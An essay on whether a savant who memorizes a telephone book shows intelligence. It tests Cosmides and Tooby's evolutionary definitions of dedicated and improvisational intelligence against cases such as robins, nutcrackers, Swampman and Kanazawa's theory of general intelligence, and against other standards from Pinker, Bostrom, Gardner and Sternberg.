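# Does a savant's narrow skill count as intelligence when its goal solves no ancestral adaptive problem?

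## The memorized telephone book and the question it raises

The phone-book case comes from evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (2002) briefly describe a hypothetical person with autism who spends all his time memorizing the telephone book, and ask whether this is intelligent behaviour. They had just proposed a definition of intelligence meant to cover every living thing, and they found it hard to apply to him.

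Cosmides and Tooby grant that the savant overcomes obstacles to reach a goal, which is a good part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. But they object that his goal is odd, because it is unrelated to any problem his ancestors had to solve, and that he pursues it at the expense of nearly all his other goals. They make both objections in one sentence, but either can hold without the other. Someone who learns a page of the directory every Sunday, and otherwise holds down a job and sees friends, pursues the odd goal without neglecting the rest. A man who does nothing but stock his larder neglects his other goals, even though finding food is a problem his ancestors had to solve.

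They then suppose that the man is a visitor from another planet, and that earlier visitors encrypted the coordinates of his home planet in the telephone book. They write that the same behaviour would now seem more intelligent, partly because anyone can recognize returning home as an adaptive problem. The visitor still neglects the rest of his life, but his memorizing now has a different goal.

They conclude that the earthbound man shows some features of intelligence and lacks others, but they do not list the features. Their sketch also leaves out most of what a judge would want to know, such as whether he succeeds, whether he could give the number for a name picked at random, and whether he could do something else if he wanted to.

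### Savants, real and invented

Cosmides and Tooby class the man as a savant, a person with a developmental or cognitive disability and one skill far above their other abilities. A savant need not be better at the skill than other people, and those who are better are exceptional. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* gives the example of Stephen Wiltshire, an autistic artist who draws highly detailed cityscapes from memory.

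Most savants have more modest skills. The psychiatrist Darold Treffert, who collected cases for decades, calls the most common kind "splinter skills" in *The savant syndrome* (Treffert, 2009). They include obsessively memorizing sports trivia, licence plate numbers or the sounds of vacuum cleaner motors. The phone-book man's skill would fit this category. Treffert estimates that about half of all savants are autistic and that the rest have another developmental disability, or an injury or disease of the nervous system. The usual estimate that one in ten autistic people has savant skills comes from a 1978 survey of parents. The psychologist Beate Hermelin thought the true rate might be as low as one or two in 200.

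The best-known real case is Kim Peek, the American who inspired the 1988 film *Rain Man*. Treffert and Wallace (2003), in *Islands of Genius*, report that Peek had memorized more than 7,600 books, along with the area codes and zip codes of the United States, and that he depended on his father for many of his basic daily needs. (Other accounts give 6,000 or 9,000 books, so the exact number is uncertain.) He also studied telephone books, or at least the maps in the front of them. According to Scientific American's *Inside the Mind of a Savant*, he could use what he had learned to give directions within any major American city or between any two of them. He is therefore a less pure case than the invented man, because his memory could have helped a lost driver.

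Memorizing the London bus network is closer to memorizing a telephone book. Scientific American's *Autistic Savants* describes people who knew the city's bus numbers, routes and home garages so well that they saw digits as buses when they had to memorize random pairs of them.

The older name for such a person, "idiot savant", is now offensive. Many histories, and Treffert, credit it to the English physician J. Langdon Down in 1887. But in the lecture passage Treffert quotes, Down refers to a term that "has been given" to these cases, which suggests he didn't coin it. Michelle Dawson (2012), in *The idiot savant story*, traced the name to an 1870 paper by the physician Édouard Séguin. Straus (2014), in *Idiots Savants, Retarded Savants, Talented Aments, Mono-Savants, Autistic Savants, Just Plain Savants*, also knows of no earlier use.

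Séguin himself explained the name as "the useless protrusion of a single faculty", accompanied by a "woeful general impotence". More than a century later, Cosmides and Tooby made two similar complaints about the phone-book man. Séguin's second charge was inability, however, while theirs is neglect, which doesn't imply that the man is unable to do the things he neglects.

Straus, who writes from the viewpoint of disability studies, would abolish the category of savant. He argues that people labelled savants are mostly autistic people with a special interest, and that they get the label only if they become very good at something the culture values, such as music. Few people value memorizing telephone numbers, so a reader who follows Straus might decline to call the phone-book man a savant, for much the same reason that other readers decline to call him intelligent.

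### Adaptive problems and two kinds of intelligence

The objection that the savant's goal is odd depends on what counts as an adaptive problem. Cosmides and Tooby define an adaptive problem as a condition that many or most of an organism's ancestors encountered repeatedly over the species' evolutionary history, and whose solution increased the reproduction of the individual or its relatives, however slightly or indirectly. Their examples are predators, the vulnerability of infants, and the need to share food as a buffer against bad luck in finding it.

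"Adaptive" is used here in its evolutionary sense, which is not about coping or living well. Male mice often kill pups that are not their own, which brings the mother back into breeding condition sooner, and this behaviour is adaptive in that sense. Clinicians use the word to describe functioning in daily life. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014) use it this way in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* when they write of a gap between a person's level of "cognitive or adaptive functioning" and a particular talent. Peek's reliance on his father concerns his adaptive functioning in the clinical sense. It does not show whether his memory for zip codes solves an adaptive problem in the evolutionary sense. A skill can easily be adaptive in one sense but not the other. For example, taking a bus alone is good clinical evidence of independence, but our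 early ancestors never had to do it.

Cosmides and Tooby define two kinds of intelligence. A system has *dedicated intelligence* when it is well designed for solving a target set of adaptive computational problems. An adaptive problem is computational if an organism solves it by picking up information and using it to regulate some other part of itself. A system is designed if it has its parts because those parts solved a problem, whether through natural selection or engineering.

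The tick is Cosmides and Tooby's simplest example. A tick waiting in a tree has a circuit that runs directly from its chemical sensors to its motor neurons. When the sensors detect butyric acid, the tick lets go and drops. Only mammals give off butyric acid, so the tick usually lands on one and drinks its blood. Nothing in the circuit represents a mammal, a meal, or any goal. Cosmides and Tooby still count the circuit as clearly intelligent in the dedicated sense, and they add that its simplicity is irrelevant.

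A system with *improvisational intelligence* must be well designed for solving adaptive problems and must also have components designed to exploit transient or novel local conditions to reach adaptive outcomes. The example is a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa who tips his arrows with poison from one local species of beetle, which is toxic only as a larva. Many people have no such beetle nearby, and many do not hunt. None of the links from larva to poison to arrow to meat held widely enough, or for long enough, for natural selection to build a circuit around it. The hunter combines these local facts to get food. Conditions count as transient or local relative to the species' history, so a fact that stays true for the hunter's whole life can still be transient.

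Both definitions apply to systems inside an organism, so judging one system intelligent doesn't settle whether the whole organism is. A bee, for example, has superb programs for foraging among flowers but cannot navigate by the stars. Likewise, the answer for the phone-book man's memory might differ from the answer for how he spends his days.

Both definitions also contain the word "adaptive". Cosmides and Tooby included it because they wanted to explain what evolved mechanisms are for, but they concede that it makes the concept of dedicated intelligence hard to apply to any system that does complicated things to solve arbitrarily chosen problems.

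### Which definition to adopt

Cosmides and Tooby also discuss a definition from the psychologist Steven Pinker that makes the case look easier. Pinker counts a creature as intelligent if it can get what it is after despite obstacles and chooses its actions by rules that track the truth. His wording does not require the goal to be ancestral. If the man really does master the directory, and changes his methods when one fails, he has a fair claim to intelligence under this definition. So two people could agree on every fact about him and still disagree about whether his behaviour counts as intelligent, because they mean different things by the word.

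The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced similar confusion over "probability", and his approach also applies here. In *Logical Foundations of Probability*, he used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. He held that we can ask whether the replacement is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than a rival, but that it makes no good sense to ask whether it is right or wrong, because the everyday concept is too inexact to settle that. Carnap proposed four tests for judging a replacement. Pei Wang adapted them to definitions of intelligence in 2019, and Joseph Chen applied them to six such definitions in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (January 2026). Chen wanted a definition that allows fair comparison between people and AI systems, but the tests do not depend on that aim.

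The first test is similarity to ordinary use. The new concept should fit most of the cases in which people have used the old word, though Carnap permitted considerable differences. In his example, the everyday word "fish" once included whales and seals, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that served them better. But a new concept can differ too much. As Chen remarks, nobody would accept a definition of intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres, however well it did on the other tests.

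Next, the concept should be exact, with rules for its use precise enough to connect it with the rest of science. Chen criticizes a dictionary entry that explains intelligence as the ability to "understand and learn well", because "understand" needs a definition as much as "intelligence" does.

Carnap calls a concept fruitful if it helps people state many general laws. He mentions psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, found no laws connecting it to anything else, and eventually dropped it. Chen checks for fruitfulness by asking whether researchers can test for the property with reasonable resources and whether the results match performance outside the test. Simplicity is the fourth and least important criterion. Carnap used it mainly to choose between concepts that do about equally well on the other three.

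Dedicated intelligence does reasonably well by Carnap's criteria. It is fairly exact, because nearly every word in its definition is itself defined, and it lets biologists compare how well alternative designs solve the same problem. It is weaker on similarity to ordinary use. It counts the tick as intelligent, which many people would resist, and it gives no clear answer about the man who memorized the directory. On Carnap's view, one awkward case does not refute a definition, just as excluding whales did not discredit the zoologists' concept of fish. But being useful for studying ticks and ants does not give the concept authority over a question it answers poorly.

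Rival definitions also have difficult cases. One of the six that Chen examines defines intelligence as whatever IQ tests measure. It is precise and has long been used in psychology, but it does not cover people who cannot take the test because they have difficulty communicating, including some savants.

Carnap found that people used "probability" for two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the relative frequency of an event in the long run. He numbered them to keep them apart. Cosmides and Tooby do the same with two kinds of intelligence, because people also use that word inconsistently. People call an improviser intelligent, but also a bat's sonar or a rice cooker that detects when the rice is done. Someone who calls the man who memorized the telephone book intelligent may mean the rice cooker's kind of intelligence, while someone who disagrees may mean the hunter's.

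Once a judge has chosen a definition of intelligence, there is still much to find out about the man himself. The judge first needs a goal to score his performance against. Cosmides and Tooby score the memorizing against ancestral problems, but a judge can also try other standards, such as what the man himself wants. The choice needs some limit, since an ingenious judge can invent a goal that makes any behaviour look like a success. The next step is to find out how the man produces his answers, because someone who works them out and someone who recalls them from a memorized list may give exactly the same replies. The judge should then look at what else he can do and how well he learns something he has never practised. Finally, if intelligence has to do with success at many goals, the judge must decide how much one brilliant success adds to a total that is otherwise very low.

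## Testing the skill against ancestral adaptive problems

Cosmides and Tooby judge intelligence by ancestral problems because they want to explain why minds contain the machinery they do. Mutation produces variants at random, and natural selection keeps those that help their bearers, or their bearers' relatives, reproduce. In their example, an animal with a slightly more sensitive retina sees predators sooner and leaves more offspring. The offspring inherit the retina and do the same, and after enough generations the whole species has it. An explanation of the retina's sensitivity therefore has to include predators. People also use their retinas to read small print, but reading played no part in how the retina evolved.

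The ancestral problem also supplies a standard of success. Cosmides and Tooby, in *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, compare a person and a female dung fly that come across the same pile of dung. The fly should land and lay her eggs, because her larvae eat dung, while the person should move away, because dung carries disease. The right response depends on how each species survived and reproduced, and can't be worked out from the smell alone. Similarly, nothing printed in a telephone book determines whether a person should look up one number, learn them all or use the book to prop open a door.

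These are good reasons for a biologist to study our ancestors' lives to learn what human memory is for, but weaker reasons for reserving the word "intelligent" for success at ancestral problems. Cosmides and Tooby don't quite reserve it that way. They write that a design's intelligence is always relative to a goal, and they allow that someone could apply a version of their definition to a machine after specifying a function for it.

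### Applying the definition clause by clause

Dedicated intelligence is a property of programs, so anyone judging it must first choose which program to judge. The phone-book man needs at least one system that stores names with their numbers and another that keeps him at the task for hours. He might have a superb memory and a faulty sense of when to stop, and Cosmides and Tooby would judge the two separately. They point out that a stroke can destroy a person's ability to speak grammatically while leaving spatial thinking intact.

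There is an evolutionary reason for working at this level. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* explains that parents pass on genes rather than behaviour itself. Those genes help to build the mechanisms that produce behaviour, so natural selection can only favour one mechanism over another. The man's memory can therefore have an evolutionary history even if there is no gene for memorizing directories.

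The system must also be computational. Cosmides and Tooby give a dead tree stump as an example of something that isn't. Its outer cells swell in the rain and squeeze the inner ones, but the squeezing regulates nothing because it does not help the stump achieve anything. The man's memory easily meets this condition if the stored numbers affect what he says when somebody asks for one.

"Designed" covers more than the products of evolution, since other processes also keep what works. Suppose the man tries grouping digits in pairs and sticks with it because he remembers more. His method then counts as designed. But the definition requires an adaptive problem, and the method solves the problem of memorizing a telephone book. His general ability to remember things meets that requirement much more plausibly than the method does.

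Cosmides and Tooby judge whether a design works "well" by its reliability, precision, efficiency and economy, summed over all the conditions the species' ancestors faced, so a single occasion proves little. They describe prey animals on the savannah that walk around any tree too dense to see through. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the tree holds no predator and the animal wastes a few calories, but the program is intelligent because it avoids a predator in the remaining case.

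Our ancestors did not have telephone books, so the savant's memory system gets the same score whether he recites a million entries without a mistake or gets every one wrong. His recitation can only serve as evidence about the mechanism. On a strict reading, then, the definition gives no direct credit for the achievement that makes people call him a savant.

The phone-book man seems to meet only part of the definition of improvisational intelligence, which requires components that exploit transient or local conditions to achieve an adaptive outcome. Telephone numbers are transient and local, since each belongs to one household in one town for a few years. A parent who learns the doctor's number and calls it when a child falls ill uses a local fact roughly as the !Kung hunter does when he uses beetle larvae. The phone-book man collects far more of these facts but, as far as Cosmides and Tooby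 tell us, never uses one to get anything, so the adaptive outcome is missing.

Cosmides and Tooby call the ability to pursue goals that lead nowhere adaptive a by-product of improvisational intelligence, though they don't connect this point to the phone-book case eleven pages earlier. An improviser often has to pursue intermediate goals that bring no reward in themselves. In their example, Zorro plays the fool to hide his identity so that he can defeat his enemies. Nobody could list all such steps in advance, so a mind that can improvise must be able to take up almost anything as a temporary goal. It will therefore also be able to pursue goals that serve no adaptive end. Cosmides and Tooby add that one difficulty in evolving such a mind is keeping its use tied to adaptive goals.

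The visitor from another planet resembles Zorro because memorizing the directory helps him get home. The earthbound man may have the same ability to adopt an arbitrary goal, but without the tie to adaptive goals. If so, his devotion to the directory would suggest both that he has improvisational intelligence and that something has gone wrong with its control. But this interpretation is supported only if he could take up other arbitrary goals as well. If he can learn only directories, we have no reason to credit him with a general ability to pursue goals of any kind.

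### The robin and the tuft of red feathers

About a page before they hesitate over the phone-book man, Cosmides and Tooby discuss a male robin that attacks a tuft of red feathers. Rival males have red breasts, so a circuit that triggers an attack at the sight of red feathers usually picks the right target. Cosmides and Tooby admit that the bird may not look particularly intelligent, but they insist that the system behind its behaviour is. They take the same view of a man who spends his time looking for pornographic pictures instead of courting women.

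They borrow the explanation from the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber. *Modularity and relevance* (Sperber, 2005) defines the *actual domain* of a module, or specialized mental mechanism, as all the inputs that meet its input conditions. Its *proper domain* is the real category of things that those conditions pick out, imperfectly but well enough. For the robin's circuit, the proper domain is rival robins, while the actual domain also includes loose feathers. Some mismatch is normal, because a circuit that never mistook feathers for a rival would need a much more elaborate test, which would take the robin more time and energy.

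Cosmides and Tooby give the robin's system full credit and the savant only a puzzled question, although both pursue something that solves no ancestral problem. The most charitable explanation is that they are judging the robin's system but asking whether the man's *behaviour* is intelligent. Asking the same question about both removes most of the contrast. Attacking a tuft is as pointless as learning a directory, and the man's memory may be as well designed as the robin's aggression.

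This also explains the case of the visitor from another planet. When we learn that the telephone book contains the coordinates of his home, we learn what his behaviour is for, but nothing new about how his memory works or how well designed it is. Cosmides and Tooby reasonably say that the behaviour would now "seem more intelligent", but their formal definition covers only the program, not the behaviour.

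A factual difference between the robin and the man remains. We can identify the ancestral problem that the robin's circuit evolved to solve, and we know which feature of the tuft triggers the circuit. Cosmides and Tooby don't say which of the man's circuits responds to the telephone book, or whether that circuit is working normally.

### Misfire, by-product or malfunction

Suppose, for illustration, that people evolved a memory system for tracking the members of a group and facts about each one, such as who is whose child and who owes whom food. A directory also lists people with a fact about each. If its entries meet the system's input conditions, the directory belongs to the system's actual domain but not to its proper domain. The man's case would then be like the robin's, and his memory would deserve the same credit.

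The skill might instead be a by-product of something that natural selection favoured for another reason. Chess and logic exams depend on abilities of this sort. Cosmides and Tooby, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expect modern people's performance on such tasks to be "generally poor and uneven", since being good at them would not have helped a hunter-gatherer. The savant's performance is uneven but not poor, so anyone who calls his skill a by-product needs to explain how it got so good. Long practice may be much of the explanation.

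In a malfunction, by contrast, a system that evolved to do something no longer does it, or does it at the wrong strength. *Are Animals Autistic Savants?* (Vallortigara, Snyder and colleagues, 2008) discusses a theory of savant skill that fits this description. According to the theory, most people's brains package raw sensory information into concepts and discard the details, while autistic savants have unusual access to the details. If the packaging is an adaptation, the skill appears where that adaptation fails. Even then, the malfunction would be in the packaging, and the memory that stores the details could still work very well. Deciding whether savants work this way requires evidence about their methods, which needs separate treatment.

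To show that something is an adaptation, Cosmides and Tooby require that it have many features well suited to solving an ancestral problem, that these features be unlikely to have arisen by chance, and that they not be better explained as by-products of another mechanism. Memorizing directories fails this test because it solves no ancestral problem. Adaptations also usually spread throughout a species, whereas few people can learn a telephone book. Anyone judging the skill should therefore apply these tests to the systems it draws on.

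It would help to test the man on lists that differ in a single respect, such as names with numbers, names with personal facts, invented words with numbers, and numbers alone. If his social memory misfires on directories, he should do best when the items resemble people and facts about people, and he should remember his actual acquaintances at least as well as other people remember theirs. If he learns the serial numbers of vacuum cleaners just as easily, the social explanation loses most of its support. If his social memory is malfunctioning, he should have trouble in its proper domain, so he would know his neighbours' numbers but keep losing track of what each of them had done.

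Such results could still have more than one explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about history, and that it is often unclear what the past was like, let alone what would have helped people survive in it. It is fairly easy to find out that a man remembers names better than serial numbers, but much harder to show that he does so because his ancestors had to remember their debts.

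### A bird that remembers thousands of hiding places

Clark's nutcracker is a bird that hides food in thousands of places and later finds them from memory. Its skill looks much like the phone-book man's, and the ancestral problem it solves is clear. Vallortigara and colleagues discuss the bird in reply to Temple Grandin, an autistic professor of animal science who argued in *Animals in Translation* that animals think much as autistic savants do.

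Vallortigara and colleagues regard the nutcracker's memory as an adaptive specialization with little or no relation to savant skill. Food-storing birds have a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory for places, than related birds that do not store food. The nutcracker's memory also does not seem to weaken its other abilities. When it has to rely on an object's appearance instead of its position, it most likely performs about as well as any ordinary bird. Savants, by contrast, have impairments outside their special skill. Vallortigara and colleagues infer from this that savant skills involve a loss of other abilities, and are therefore different in kind from the nutcracker's memory.

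Savants have a disability by definition, so finding impairments in them does not show that their skill caused those impairments. Adaptations can also have drawbacks. Cosmides and Tooby consider the resources needed to run a system when they assess its design, and none of their tests for an adaptation requires it to have no drawbacks. Vallortigara and colleagues concede that a compensating reduction elsewhere in the bird's brain might be hard to locate and that no research had focused on looking for one.

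London's licensed taxi drivers have a skill that seems to come with drawbacks. Researchers found that the rear part of their hippocampus was larger and the front part relatively smaller. A later study compared them with bus drivers, who follow fixed routes but have similar driving experience and stress. The taxi drivers knew London's landmarks better but were worse at taking in new visual and spatial information. Their skill came from training, and nobody supposes that evolution prepared them for London or that they are ill. So we can't tell whether a skill is an adaptation, a by-product or a malfunction from the fact that it has a drawback.

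Grandin replied in a box printed with the essay. She suspects that birds with savant-like memories for food stores or migration routes are less flexible in their thinking than other birds. She notes that autistic people do poorly on a test that requires them to switch from sorting cards by shape to sorting them by colour, and she proposes a similar test for birds. The experimenter trains each bird to peck a lever when a light comes on, changes the signal to a sound, then switches back and forth between the two. Grandin predicts that food-storing and migratory birds will need more trials to adjust than species without such memories.

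How quickly a nutcracker switches from lights to sounds is a fair test of whether its memory can be used for other tasks. It would be much weaker evidence about whether that memory is an adaptation, because a bird that switched slowly would still have a memory well suited to recovering food. The phone-book man's skill lacks that fit with an ancestral problem, and it is not standard in his species. But if a nutcracker in a laboratory learned the positions of a thousand bottle tops, its goal would be as odd as his, and few biologists would say that its memory had become less well designed.

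### Making intelligence depend on history

On Cosmides and Tooby's account, two systems that work in exactly the same way can differ in intelligence because they came about differently. A thought experiment in the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1987 essay *Knowing One's Own Mind* shows how strange the consequences can be. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and appears to continue his work.

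Davidson used the story to argue that Swampman would have no thoughts and would mean nothing by his words, because he has no history with the things they refer to. The story is also a problem for the concept of dedicated intelligence. None of Swampman's parts exists because it solved a problem for him or an ancestor, so by that account, when he first appears, nothing in him is designed and he has neither kind of intelligence. Yet he and an ordinary physical twin would learn the same telephone book equally fast. Many readers will take this as proof that intelligence depends on what a system can do now, regardless of its origin.

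The philosopher Ruth Millikan accepts the strange result that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or purposes. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she argued that a thing's proper function is, roughly, what earlier things of its kind did that helps explain why there are more of them. She discussed the double in the same book, three years before Davidson's Swampman. In a later defence, she explained that she was offering a theoretical definition, not analysing the everyday word. Carnap would have understood that if a concept is useful in biology, it matters little that it conflicts with our intuitions about a creature that will never exist.

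Millikan can also use history to describe failure. A stopped heart is still for pumping blood, which is hard to explain from what it can do now. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the larger system. On his account, Swampman's heart has a function straight away, but the function of a heart that contributes nothing is harder to explain. A judge who wants to know whether the savant's memory is misfiring or malfunctioning can therefore use history.

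This is a good defence of history in a theory of *function*, but it doesn't follow that a theory of intelligence needs history too. A judge could use evolution to find out what human memory is for, and present performance to decide how intelligent a given use of it is. The savant gives us little reason to choose between history and performance, since his ancestry is as long as anyone's. Swampman's case does require a choice, though perhaps only for a day. If he replaces a memory trick that fails with one that works, the new trick is there because it works, which is all that Cosmides and Tooby mean by design, but he still has no adaptive problems because he has no ancestors.

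### Whether novelty should count in the savant's favour

Cosmides and Tooby count the unfamiliarity of the man's goal against him. One could argue the reverse, that people show general intelligence precisely when evolution has left them no ready answer. The evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa developed a similar theory in *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), which proposed that general intelligence is itself one specialized mechanism among many, and that it specializes in evolutionarily novel problems. On this view, our ancestors' lives were so stable that inherited mechanisms dealt with nearly everything. Occasionally, though, they faced something unprecedented, such as a brush fire started by lightning near the camp, the worst drought in a century removing all the usual foods, or a flash flood cutting a person off from the band. People who could reason their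 way out of these situations survived.

Kanazawa was partly reacting to Cosmides and Tooby. He complains that they never explain how a bundle of specialized mechanisms produces an ability to improvise, and he finds it unlikely that something so important could have arisen without natural selection favouring it directly. He thinks general intelligence matters so much today because nearly everything around us except other people is new. His examples include books and telephones, so a telephone book surely counts as new too.

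Kanazawa's ancestral examples, however, do not support counting the phone-book man's skill as intelligence. The people in them want to escape a fire, find food and rejoin their companions. These goals are ancient, and only the circumstances, and so the means, are new. The phone-book man's goal is itself new, and he may pursue it by simple repetition, which requires no new idea. Even if Kanazawa's theory is correct, it does not imply that having a goal nobody's ancestors had is a sign of intelligence.

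The theory itself also faces strong objections. Kanazawa identifies general intelligence with *g*, the statistical factor that summarizes the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, reply that *g* describes differences between people, whereas an adaptation is a mechanism inside a person. They compare *g* to birth weight. Differences in birth weight may help cause differences in health, athletic ability and survival, and a statistician who could not weigh babies might infer the differences in weight from those later outcomes. It would still be a mistake to conclude that people contain a birth-weight mechanism. Everyone has a birth weight, just as everyone would have some level of *g*, but neither is an organ. If Borsboom and Dolan are right, even a close study of how the phone-book man thinks could not,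 alone, reveal *g*.

Kanazawa answered in 2010 that universal adaptations also vary between people. For example, all healthy humans walk on two legs, but some run faster than others. *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggested*, a 2011 comment by Penke, Borsboom and colleagues, uses Borsboom and Dolan's argument to reject the analogy. We can identify legs without measuring differences in running speed, but psychologists know of g only through differences between people.

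The theory does make a testable prediction. If general intelligence (g) is a separate mechanism for solving novel problems, people with high g should do better than others on those problems and no better on ancient ones. Kanazawa cites American survey data in which scores on a ten-word vocabulary test correlate at 0.53 with years of schooling and 0.19 with income, but at -0.12 with number of children. He treats schooling and income as novel challenges and parenthood as an ancient one. The comparison is shaky because the number of children people have depends on how many they want, and Kanazawa acknowledges that very bright people may not want to marry or have children.

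He also takes autism to show that general intelligence is independent of the mechanism for reading minds, because some autistic people have normal IQs yet find it hard to work out what others know. He concedes in a note that low IQ is much more common among autistic people than among others, which suggests that the two are not independent.

Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011), in *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content*, tested the prediction more directly. They used the Wason selection task, a reasoning puzzle in which a person reads a rule of the form "if P, then Q" and decides which cards to turn over to see whether anyone has broken it. The correct cards show P and not-Q. Most people fail when the rule is abstract, but do far better when it concerns cheating or danger. Cosmides had explained this by proposing that humans evolved specialized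 mechanisms for detecting cheats.

Kaufman and colleagues gave 70 problems to 112 students aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge, England. Some problems involved arbitrary rules, such as that diet soda must come in a purple container. Others involved precautions, such as wearing a wetsuit to surf in cold water, and the rest involved social exchange, such as washing a motorcycle in return for borrowing it. The researchers estimated each student's g from separate tests.

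As Cosmides would expect, the students did better on precautions and social exchange than on arbitrary rules. But g predicted accuracy on all three, with correlations of 0.25 for arbitrary rules, 0.36 for precautions and 0.44 for social exchange. On Kanazawa's theory, only the arbitrary rules should have shown a relationship, yet theirs was the weakest. Kaufman and colleagues warn against reading much into that order, because the arbitrary problems measured ability less reliably, which tends to shrink a correlation. Still, there are clear correlations for precautions and social exchange, where Kanazawa's theory predicts none. Discussing the study in *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* (2011), Kaufman adds that Kanazawa overlooks how often a trait that evolved for one purpose ends up serving others.

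The study tested able teenagers on one type of puzzle and included no savants. Still, it counts against dividing the mind into an ancient part that runs on instinct and a modern part that does the thinking. People seem to use general abilities on ancient problems too, so we can't tell from a problem's age which kind of intelligence went into solving it.

Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, goes further and denies that anything could evolve as an adaptation to novelty. Natural selection needs conditions that recur over many generations, and a novel event by definition hasn't recurred. He argues that Kanazawa's emergencies are new only in their details and still involve relations that have always existed: causes have effects, some events predict others, and similar things behave in similar ways. A new fire, for example, resembles earlier fires, and water puts it out as it did before.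 In Koenigshofer's view, general intelligence consists of adaptations to these very abstract and very old regularities.

If he is right, the age of the telephone book matters less than what the man does with it. Such abilities are of little use for most of a directory, because a person's name does not determine their number. But in many older directories, a number's first digits identified the local exchange, and so the part of town. A savant who noticed this and used a stranger's address to guess the first digits of a number he had never seen would be relying on one of Koenigshofer's ancient relations.

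## Choosing another standard for the goal

Cosmides and Tooby judge a skill by how well it solves ancestral problems because they want to know how minds came to be built. Someone judging a savant may not share that aim, and could reasonably use another standard, but any standard has to include a goal. Cosmides and Tooby describe two desert ants returning to the nest. One takes the shortest route, which saves energy and gives predators less time to catch her, while the other wanders before getting home. We think the direct ant is more intelligent only because we assume that both are trying to get home, and if ants made maps, the wandering ant might be the more intelligent one.

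Psychologists and philosophers have proposed at least four other standards: what the agent wants, what a culture values, how well the agent does in life and, for a machine, what its maker built it to do. They lead to different answers about whether the man who memorizes the telephone book is showing intelligence.

### What the man himself wants

Pinker judges a creature by its own goal, whatever that is. As Cosmides and Tooby report his argument, we would give a creature little credit if its actions had nothing to do with reality, as when someone who wants to split a log swings the axe at empty space. That requirement concerns how a creature pursues its goal, and it applies wherever the goal came from. So if the phone-book man wants to memorize the directory, we should ask whether he is making progress and what he does when he finds a page missing.

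Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a fuller defence of judging intelligence without regard to its goal. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He is writing about artificial minds, and one of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which an agent can use for anything. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception applies to a savant who wants to learn a telephone book.

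John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes a human counterpart to the sand-counter, an imaginary man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls describes him as otherwise intelligent and able to support himself by solving difficult mathematical problems. He expects us to be surprised and to look for a hidden explanation, such as a fear of other people. But he thinks that if the man really enjoys nothing else, a rational plan of life for him will centre on counting grass.

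Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, which many philosophers take to include having sensible preferences. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be excellent at planning and therefore highly intelligent. Similarly, a judge might think it irrational to give one's life to a directory without thinking that the person who does it is stupid.

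The usual complaint about this standard is that it is too generous, because people expect more of an intelligent person than skill at getting whatever he happens to want. Even Armstrong, who defends the independence of intelligence and goals, remarks in *General purpose intelligence* that "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better term. Hardly anyone would object to calling the phone-book man an efficient learner of telephone numbers, if he is one, but people disagree about whether to call that efficiency intelligence.

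### What a culture values

The psychologist Howard Gardner argued that people have several separate intelligences. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), he defined an intelligence as an ability to solve problems or create products that at least one culture values. He wanted the concept to cover more than Western schools test. Sailors in the Caroline Islands, for example, navigate between islands by the stars, a skill that school exams would not measure.

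If the standard is cultural value, whether the phone-book man's skill counts as intelligence depends on when and where he lives. Before telephone companies had computers, an operator who knew the directory would have been useful to everyone who called for a number. Now anyone with a phone can search for it. The man's skill could therefore have stopped counting as intelligence in the last few decades, even though he was still doing the same thing.

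Gardner could reasonably reply that his definition identifies kinds of ability and doesn't grade particular performances. Most cultures value a good memory for names and facts, even if they no longer need anyone to learn a directory. But this means judging the savant's memory instead of his memorizing, much as the definition of dedicated intelligence does, and it leaves open whether he is using his memory intelligently. The definition is also easy to satisfy. A few hundred people who hold memory contests might count as a cultural setting that values the skill, and the skill would then qualify for a reason that has little to do with the savant.

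### How well he gets on in life

David Wechsler, who devised the IQ tests that bear his name, defined intelligence as a person's overall capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg similarly defined "successful intelligence" as the ability to achieve one's goals in life, within one's own society, by making the most of one's strengths and correcting or working around one's weaknesses. People can do this by adapting to their surroundings, changing them or moving somewhere that suits them better. Both psychologists were trying to capture something that matters outside the testing room, so it is fair to question what the tests have measured if a person's cleverness never helps them to live.

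Wechsler defines intelligence as an *overall* capacity, so if the phone-book man cannot shop, travel or look after himself, knowing a million telephone numbers won't make up for it. He could more easily count as intelligent under Sternberg's definition, because the goals are the person's own. Suppose he wants little besides the directory, and has found a quiet room and a relative who is happy to bring him meals. He has arguably chosen his surroundings well. If he also wants friends and has none, he is failing at something he cares about. Cosmides and Tooby's sketch fits this second case better, since they say that he pursues the directory at the expense of nearly all his other goals, which implies that he has some.

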